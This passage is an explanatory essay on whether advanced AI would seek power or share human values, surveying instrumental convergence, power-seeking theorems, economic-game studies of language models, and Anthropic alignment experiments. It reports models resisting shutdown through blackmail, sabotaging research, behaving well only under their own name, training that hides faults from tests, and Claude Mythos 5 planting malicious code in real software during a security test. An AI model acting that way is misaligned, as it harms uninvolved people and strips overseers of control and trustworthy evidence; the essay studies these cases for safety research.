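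Bostrom starts from the same premise and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If goals don't come from intelligence, neither does concern for people, and a machine can take people's resources without any urge to dominate them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who developed this idea before Bostrom, wrote of "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A machine might likewise take over a power station because doing so would help it achieve its other goals.

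In a public online debate in 2019, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which protects itself because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. According to the record on the French site Parlons Futur, he stressed that the robot would do this even if nobody had given it emotions, a survival instinct or a wish for power.

Zador and LeCun give good grounds for thinking that a machine needn't want power for its own sake. Russell's coffee robot doesn't want it for its own sake either, but it still has a reason to stay switched on so that it can deliver the coffee. The example answers their argument, but it doesn't show how much trouble the robot would cause. A robot with one cup to deliver has a reason to stay on for only a few minutes, and a reason to resist being switched off only if that is easier than finding another way to get the coffee delivered. In *Review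 of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complained that everyone involved had missed the question they should have been debating, which is how probable it is that seeking power would be an agent's best option, given what we believe about its goals.

The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), wrote that machines are "inherently self-less" and can therefore easily learn to cooperate. But "selfless" can mean having no concern for oneself or having concern for others. The pi machine is selfless only in the first sense, and it will cooperate only when cooperating produces digits.

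Pinker also argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to understand what people mean, so an AI that flooded a town because someone had told it to maintain the water level behind a dam would be stupid, not superintelligent. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but it doesn't apply to a machine that understands what the dam's owner wants and has a different goal.

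At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed that evolution shows that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that his view of evolution may be skewed, and that people fear desire in a machine rather than intelligence. But if Russell is right, even a mundane desire, such as wanting to fetch coffee, gives a machine some reason to survive.

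### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

Fox and Shulman considered three ways intelligence might lead a machine to behave well without anyone giving it good motives, just as a machine might behave badly without bad ones. They thought none of the three was reliable.

A machine might treat people well because doing so served its other goals. People often do favours hoping to get something back or build a reputation. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox explained that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, reward and punish. Humans may be unable to monitor, reward or punish a superintelligence.

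A much more intelligent mind might also acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, which could win it allies, as visibly sincere loyalty does among humans. But Joshua Fox (2012) notes in *Benevolence* that this works only to the extent that others can see an agent's true motives. The agent must also have something to gain from their trust. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a related worry that honesty and helpfulness in humans may depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between humans and a superintelligence.

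A powerful AI might also come to value human welfare for its own sake. Some people who start helping others for the rewards end up caring about the people they help, a change that Fox associates with Kant. He thinks a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way, because replacing its final goals would usually make it less likely to achieve the original ones. Dung similarly expects a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity to keep them, however good it is at moral judgement.

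Fox and Shulman do not rule out that designers could deliberately make a machine benevolent. Their argument is weaker for a machine that doesn't yet have settled goals, because it would have less to protect when it started to care about someone.

### When one side is much stronger

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first of these routes fails when another round is too unlikely. Each hunter got 3 a round if both shared, or 5 once and then 1 a round by cheating, so sharing was worthwhile only if *d*, the chance of another round, was at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

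Now suppose that one side is so strong that it can still take 4 a round after betraying the other. It has a reason to cooperate only if

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2

For the stronger side to keep cooperating, it would need a discount factor greater than 1, which is impossible. It therefore does better by betraying the weaker side, however long the two expect to deal with each other.

| Chance of another round | Total from always cooperating | Total from betraying now and taking 4 a round afterwards |
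|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 401 |

A longer future makes cooperation more attractive between equals, but when one side is stronger, it makes betrayal more attractive to that side, because the stronger side gains in every later round as well as the first.

The payoffs can measure anything an agent wants. An egoist counts its own welfare and the pi machine counts digits, but both make the same calculation and behave the same way. A weak machine that depends on humans is in the position of the hunter who would get only 1 a round after cheating, so it has a reason to cooperate. That reason disappears once the machine is strong enough to take 4. Bostrom warns that such a machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" when it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating. Years of good behaviour from a weak machine are therefore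 poor evidence of how it would behave if it were strong.

Reciprocity could still work if humans had more to offer. If cooperating with them earned the machine 4.5 a round, the threshold would fall to (5 − 4.5)/(5 − 4) = 0.5 again. Other powerful agents might also punish the machine for betraying humans, which would reduce the 4 it gets in each round after the betrayal.

Concern for the weaker side has a more lasting effect. Suppose the human gets 3 a round from cooperation and nothing after a betrayal, and the machine values the human's payoff two-thirds as much as its own. Cooperation is then worth 3 + ⅔ × 3 = 5 a round to the machine. Betrayal would also give it 5 at first, but only 4 a round afterwards. This machine would keep cooperating even if humans had no way to reward or punish it.

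### From useful to catastrophic

Recent critics accept that power is useful but question how much follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
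- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. So Goal Realization is true of him and money, but that doesn't mean he will do whatever brings him the most money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can want power without wanting to obliterate every competitor, perhaps because it gives some weight to the people who live in those countries. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguments for convergence tend to assume a mind with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents have no single goal that governs all the others.

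The agents in all of these examples already care about something besides power, and usually about other people. A mind with a different origin might not, but it might instead have many goals, including some that give it reason not to harm people. The instrumental convergence thesis can't rule that out.

Some people try to fill the gap by arguing that developers will probably build *misaligned* AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers didn't intend. Thorstad replies that this term covers even very minor faults, such as valuing people's drinking green tea slightly too much. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

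Training can produce the wrong goals. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks these cases reveal little about more capable systems, which understand what people want. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, which is moral competence, but Thorstad's argument also needs evidence of moral motivation.

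### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and his colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in one of four states. It is switched off in one and still running in the other three. Suppose the states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the agent, but we don't know which is worth which. Being switched off is best in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign these values, and in the rest the agent does better by staying on. The theorem extends this reasoning to far more complicated environments, and shows that options which keep more possibilities open tend to be best for most ways of assigning the values.

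Thorstad accepts the mathematics but has three objections to what people infer from it. One is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is better able to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help people or save the whales.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a place with a huge number of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has seven states and there are still three outside, the same count makes Dreamland the best choice in 70% of cases. Either developers could make most AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. If the agent would see this, counting states was never a good guide to what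 it would do.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that a trained AI, like a person, doesn't get its values by random assignment. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these acts would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he had a 50% chance of becoming one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Belrose and Pope reply similarly to arguments that count possible goals. Both replies show that the count is a poor estimate of the danger, but not that training produces safe values.

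### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would have random desires, and asks what she would probably do. If Sia has just two options with different expected consequences, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one brings power. For example, she might want to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources would only delay her.

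One of the three biases Gallow finds is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to many different outcomes tends to be about average for her, while one with a definite outcome might be the thing she wants most. The effect can be small. In one of his examples, she chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

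She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires change. The three possible results are then keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

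Finally, Sia tends to prefer options that give her more choices later. If she will see ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, there is a 90% chance that her favourite comes after the first day, so she will probably wait. But this isn't a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. Because roulette can lead to more choices, she would probably play if her desires were random.

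Gallow's results depend on what "random" means. Sia, his hypothetical AI, might value a world with a million digits of pi and hate an otherwise identical world with one digit more. The pi machine always prefers more digits, and extra computers are nearly always useful for a goal with that kind of pattern. Replying to critics online, Gallow said that they should object to his way of spreading probability over desires, but asked what the alternative should be. That is a fair question for anyone who claims that most goals lead to power-seeking. If they mean only goals with a certain pattern, they have to explain why an AI would have such a goal.

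Other critics question the assumptions behind the thesis. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts he considers don't support its alarming conclusions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Even if they are right, an agent that can foresee the effects of a change to its goals may still prefer to avoid it.

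### How far power is worth pursuing

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another allows, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. The extra options can't hurt the agent and might help. Survival usually fits this description, because an agent that survives could still choose to do nothing.

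Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which position gives the agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

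| Agent | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid disaster, while one that is hard to please wants the power to get the one thing it likes. So nobody can say which position of power an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

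The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than that, whatever its goals, and almost absolute power would be almost as attractive. The thesis is a better guide to what an AI will do if the AI has a good chance of getting such power, and much less useful if the AI is among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. One agent's power also needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

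A weaker claim survives these criticisms. Suppose an agent plans far ahead, has a goal that more resources would nearly always serve, and has no other goal that counts against harming people. It then has a reason to stay in operation, protect its goals and gain power, even if it has no wish to survive or rule for its own sake. Whether it acts on that reason depends on the risks, what it would have to give up, and how much power it could gain. The claim doesn't show that most superintelligences would be like this, or that a typical one would try to disempower humanity. To predict what a particular AI would do, people need evidence about what its training has led it to value.

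## Minds trained on human writing

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI would be neither selfish nor altruistic by default, and he expected it to get its goals from its programmers. Developers now build AI differently, starting with *pre-training*, in which a program adjusts a language model's internal settings until the model is good at predicting each next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train the model on other tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, and on giving replies that people or other AI models rate highly.

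Human writing is full of human motives. If a mother's letters to her son at university keep asking whether he is eating properly, a model has to learn something about what she cares about to predict the next line. So even if most possible minds have nothing like human values, a mind that learned nearly everything from people might have them. Heylighen makes a version of this objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claiming that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge.

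The objection is about prediction, not the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, asking what people would do could help a good deal in predicting what a far more intelligent descendant of today's models would do.

### Learning in one lifetime

People who expect AI to have alien goals often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but humans still invented contraception. By analogy, developers who reward an AI for being helpful may end up with one that wants something else entirely.

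Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on what genes can encode, thinks this is the wrong comparison. Like Turner, he holds that evolution supplied only rewards and ways of learning, and that experience did the rest. Training an AI, he argues, resembles learning from experience. A child's learning and an AI's training both change the mind directly by adjusting a vast number of connections, whereas evolution could change minds only indirectly, by altering a comparatively short genome. Researchers can also study billions of living examples of how learning produces values in humans, while evolution produced our species only once, under conditions that nobody can observe.

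Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people want descendants above everything else. A reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and early humans had thoughts about food and friends but none about genetic fitness. A language model already has concepts of honesty and kindness when developers start to reward it for honest and kind replies, so developers may not face the same obstacle.

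On this account, values can survive a large gain in ability. Someone who grew up with dogs and loves them would be unlikely to use enormous power to rid the world of dogs. People also don't simply chase the rewards that shaped them. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family, because they have come to care about that person and not just about their own pleasure.

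One of Pope's answers, though, supports the older argument. A reader asked about a snake with human intelligence that grew up among people and took chemistry classes with them. Pope replied that the snake would probably learn to value very different things than its classmates did, because it would lack their innate rewards.

A language model is closer to the snake than to the classmates. The dog lover enjoyed the company of dogs, while pre-training strengthens whatever helps a model produce the word "dog" in the right place. Later training rewards replies that people like, which is closer to rewarding kindness, but people also like flattery. Pope gives good reasons to look at how developers trained a system before looking at how humans evolved, but that training is only partly like a human upbringing.

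### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection on their book's website, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* (LLMs are large language models). They imagine an excellent actress who studies the drunks in one bar until she can predict what each of them will say next. This doesn't make her drunk, and if it did, she would predict them less well, because she might forget whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. Likewise, a model that became confused while learning to predict accounts of drug trips would predict them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one of them.

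A model cannot use the human shortcut of imagining itself in someone else's place. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that concern for all sentient beings is much more likely to exist in an alien society than to arise on its own in an AI that has only predicted human text and solved artificial problems.

They extend the point to a model trained only on the kindest things people have written. Such a model might make them cry, they say, but its kindness would still be a performance.

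The comparison works well for pre-training. A model that can continue a saint's diary and a murderer's confession equally well can't share the motives of both writers, and predicting text doesn't require it to adopt the motives of either.

The comparison with an actress playing a drunk works less well once developers take a system that could imitate almost anyone and train it to play one character, a helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. The actress had a life and plans of her own before she took the role, so everyone knows there is a sober woman behind the performance. The comparison assumes that a language model also has aims apart from its character's, but the model had no earlier life, and whether it has such aims is disputed.

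Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an inner "actress" could in principle come to resemble the character that developers train her to play, but they say this needs its own argument. It also needs evidence, which researchers have looked for in how models treat others.

### Four models before and after reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. The title comes from a study by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that result.

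The main test was a *public goods game* with four players. Each player either keeps some points or puts them in a shared pot, which doubles and is then split equally among all four. Suppose each starts with 10 points. If all four contribute, each ends with 20. If one keeps her points while the others contribute, she ends with 25 and they each end with 15. A player gets back only 5 of the 10 points she contributes, so she scores higher by keeping them, whatever the others do. But her contribution also gives the other three 5 points each.

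Li and Shirado ran the game 100 times in each condition with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. When it answered directly, it contributed 96% of the time. When they had it divide the decision into fifteen steps and work through them, it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced contributions by 58%.

Next, they compared models from four companies with *reasoning models* from the same companies, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The models played the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another player, who has no say. Each model played each game 100 times.

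| Company | Models compared | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, then o1 | 50%, then 42% | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 47%, then 30% | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3, then R1 | 49%, then 28% | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
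| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the same model with extended thinking | 41%, then 32% | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

Every reasoning model gave less than its counterpart. But GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, and their training may differ in other ways that affect cooperation. The test with steps, which used only GPT-4o, avoids this problem, and so does the comparison of Claude with and without extended thinking. Reasoning reduced contributions in both tests, by about two-thirds for GPT-4o but only 6 percentage points for Claude.

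The differences between companies are just as large. DeepSeek's V3, without extended reasoning, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude, with extended reasoning, cooperated in 96. Both had learned from huge amounts of human text, so the text alone didn't determine how either would play.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game, in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, because saying the game would repeat might have led the models to draw on training data about cooperation being beneficial in repeated games. They also kept the number of points small, since o1 cooperated more when it had more points.

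All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned an average of 3,932 points over the ten rounds. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but the models also influenced each other, with GPT-4o contributing less over the rounds and o1 contributing more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

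### Paying to punish free riders

People often keep cooperation going by punishing those who don't contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions, each with its own pot. The tokens in a pot grew by 60%, and the institution's members shared them equally.

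One of the institutions allowed *sanctions*. Its members received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away. If everyone joined this institution, each player would finish the round with 52 tokens if they all contributed everything and 40 if they all contributed nothing.

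The copies couldn't talk to one another, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. The instructions explained the rules and the history of play but deliberately left out any goal or hint about how to behave. The table compares some of the results with those of people who played a similar game in a 2006 study.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders (contributed 5 or less) | Average tokens per round |
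|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | not given | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The reasoning models in the last five rows all contributed less than the models without extended reasoning. But o3-mini contributed more as its amount of reasoning increased, so more reasoning doesn't always make a model greedier.

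Greed doesn't explain o3-mini's low earnings either. At the medium setting, every copy always joined the institution with sanctions, so each started with 40 tokens. Their average contribution of 11.07 tokens should have added 0.6 × 11.07, or 6.6, bringing each copy to 46.6. They finished with 41.5, so they must have destroyed about 5 tokens each per round by punishing one another. At the high setting, they earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if all of them had joined that institution and contributed nothing, partly because they sometimes chose the other institution and missed the extra 20 tokens.

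The models also had to justify each choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that groups that cooperated successfully tended to give reasons about the common good, while groups that failed tended to give reasons about maximising their own payoff. A model's stated reasons are uncertain evidence of its motives, because they may leave out much of what produced its choice. This problem is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a report from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models.

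### Egoism or a game to win

The points bought nothing and so did nothing for the model's welfare, which means that keeping them doesn't make it an egoist. A mother who bankrupts her children at Monopoly doesn't love them any less, because they all know the aim is to win. A model that keeps its points may likewise have treated the game as a contest with a correct strategy. For example, one of GPT-4o's five-step lists for the public goods game began with clarifying the objective and ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest". A player who follows that list will keep the points whether or not it would help a person in trouble.

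However, the models did not always choose the move that scored highest. In the dictator game, a player scores highest by giving nothing, but o1 did so in only 16% of trials and gave away 42% of the points on average. Li and Shirado also ran games in which a model could give up points to punish someone who had cheated a third player. The model played only once, so punishing could only lower its score. Even so, o1 punished the cheat in 59 of 100 trials, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in all 100, though it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

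Neither an egoist nor a player bent on winning would behave like this. One possible explanation is that each game resembles different parts of the text the models learned from. Textbooks teach that a rational player defects in the prisoner's dilemma, while stories and newspapers often show cheats getting the punishment they deserve. R1 may have followed the textbooks in one game and the stories in the other. People wrote both, but a person who always cheated her partners and always paid to punish other cheats would seem very strange.

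The same doubt applies to the generous models. GPT-4o split the points equally with an imaginary player in 99% of dictator games, probably more consistently than any group of real people would. It may have learned that an equal split is the expected answer without caring about the other player.

A better test would make someone's welfare depend on the model's choice, or at least make the model believe it did. Developers have also replaced all of these models with far more capable ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The tests are still useful for showing why we shouldn't infer motives from a score, since the same model can look generous or stingy depending on the game.

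### Teaching a model why

Researchers can compare kinds of training more directly by changing what one model learns and watching what it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional tests in which an AI faces a moral dilemma. In one, engineers plan to shut the AI down, and it can blackmail them. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, had behaved badly in such tests.

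Kutasov and colleagues considered whether earlier training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They now think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests gave the model control of tools such as email. With little training for that situation, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as human writers often do when the main character is an AI.

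This explanation fits well with the results of a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often under its own name, and much more often when the instructions gave the AI a different name. Most of its training in good conduct had been about a character called Claude, and some of its good conduct depended on the name.

This complicates the objection from human data. Human writing expresses human values, but it also includes accounts of con men and tyrants, and stories about murderous robots. A model trained on it learns both what people would do and what they expect an AI to do. In the dilemmas, the expectations about AI seem to have had more influence.

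Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. They used models whose pre-training had ended before Anthropic published the tests, so the pre-training data couldn't have included them. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three dilemmas for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | none | 22% |
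| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had little effect by itself. Adding the reasons for the action worked far better. The most surprising result is in the last row, because those examples contained no tools and no dilemmas for the AI itself. In them, a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asked the AI what to do. Learning to give good advice changed what the model did when it faced such a dilemma itself, with less than a twenty-eighth of the text.

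The training depended on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each reply, then revised it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out the revision, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as without the training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Further training by reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement. So the model had learned how an AI behaves partly from fiction, and better fiction changed what it had learned.

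These results support Pope's claim that the content of training shapes what a system does in ways people can understand. They also weaken the actress comparison, because stories about other subjects shouldn't have reduced blackmail if learning to predict noble words only taught a model to perform in scenes it had rehearsed. But a sceptic can reply that the model has learned a better part and now plays it in more scenes. The tests measure only conduct, so they can't show whether a model that behaves well in a fictional dilemma has good values or is playing a part.

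### When good conduct fails to carry over

Other results from Anthropic are less encouraging. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero. But in situations very different from the training examples, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which hadn't trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it keeps a fault from showing up in the test without removing much of it.

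Lindsey wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice examples is consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and reported which ones generalized, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Someone who knows only that a developer trained a model to be kind should therefore expect it to be kind in some contexts but not others.

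People's characters are also inconsistent, and an accountant who is honest at work may lie to her husband. But her motives stay much the same from one setting to another, and people who know her can often guess when she will act against them. Nobody would expect a nurse to become more willing to sabotage research because her new employer called her by the wrong name. A detail that small can change how a language model behaves, and observers don't have a lifetime of experience with similar minds to help them predict which details matter.

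In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which the institute's researchers recreated the situation. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

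In Myers and Everett's terms, the model showed moral competence without matching motivation, whether or not an internalist would count its answer as a sincere moral judgement. However, while attacking, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, so it may not have been acting on the belief it stated when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for this invalid, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway.

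People also act against their own judgement, as when ethics professors condemn eating meat but still eat it, so the gap between judgement and action doesn't by itself make the model alien. But a man who told a friend that an attack would hurt innocent people, and then carried it out, would usually have a motive his friend could recognise, such as money, anger or fear. Nothing suggests that the model had any of these motives when it used the attack to complete its task.

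### How far the comparison with humans carries

Human values predict today's models best in conversation, where the models most resemble the text they learned from. A reader can predict well what a model will say about cruelty to a child, or whether it will think a broken promise matters, by asking what a thoughtful person would say. Yudkowsky's 2001 picture would have led readers to expect much less. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most current language models fairly well aligned. evhub also compares what Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and thought better with what a typical human would want. evhub thinks the choice would be close, but would probably pick Claude.

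That is one researcher's judgement, and evhub remains very worried about later models. It also concerns a model's values at their best, whereas the failures so far came when models were acting rather than conversing. Claude 4 had learned to behave well in conversations but lost much of that good conduct when it had tools to use. Mythos 5 answered a question correctly but did the wrong thing in a task. A superintelligence would matter mainly for what it did, so predictions based on human values are least reliable for the behaviour people most need to predict.

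The proportion of human material in training may also shrink. Pre-training teaches a model to continue what people wrote, but training on maths problems or programming tasks rewards any method that gets the right answer, whether or not a person would have used it. If developers get more of a system's intelligence from tasks like these, human writing could have less influence on its habits. The reasoning models gave less in the economic games, which is consistent with this, but those comparisons can't separate the effect of such training from the effect of thinking for longer.

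However, a system may not need human motives to behave well. Carlsmith (2025) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training may produce a tangle of strange drives, but argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this would be fatal mainly if developers wanted the system to pursue some long-term outcome as hard as it could. They could aim instead for a system that follows instructions and refuses any chance to seize power. Its reasons for refusing could be quite unlike a person's, so long as it refused every time. He compares it to image-recognition software. Such software makes mistakes that no person would make, which shows that it doesn't see as people do, but it can still be reliable enough for everyday use.

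Under Carlsmith's proposal, an observer has to predict whether the machine will refuse in situations it hasn't met before, rather than what a human would want in its place. She can gather evidence by testing the machine in many other situations. But Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make this prediction harder, because people can't easily tell how such motives will apply to a new case. He also thinks that relying on them in machines more intelligent than humans would be extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

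## Human values as a forecast and as a target

People can use human values to predict what another mind will want, or to decide what to build it to want. A farmer's prediction that an untended field will fill with thistles gives her no reason to want thistles or to give up her plan to grow wheat. Likewise, human values can be a bad forecast of what a superintelligence will want and still be a good target for its designers.

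*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) similarly distinguishes *anthropomorphic bias*, the assumption that an AI will behave like a human, from *anthropomorphic design*, deliberately building an AI that resembles a human mind in important ways. The argument against judging other minds by ourselves applies only to the bias. It makes design more important, because if intelligence doesn't supply goals, a machine will care about people only if something else leads it to.

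The argument could still indirectly weaken the case for human values as a target. It traces them to accidents of natural selection and culture, and a critic might ask why a superintelligence should serve the results of accidents. Yudkowsky (2004) replies in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that any alternative the critic proposes also comes from a human brain, so wanting AI to serve a purpose higher than human wishes is itself a human wish. This reply means that nobody can choose a target from a standpoint outside human values, but it doesn't answer the debunking arguments, because it doesn't show that those values are correct.

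### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's attempt to describe the target without listing what humans value. He begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he wants the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was.

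An AI following CEV would work out what people would want if four things about them were different:

- **They knew more.** Fred would know where the diamond is.
- **They thought faster**, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so it isn't part of his volition.
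- **They had grown up further together.** The AI would imagine people arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

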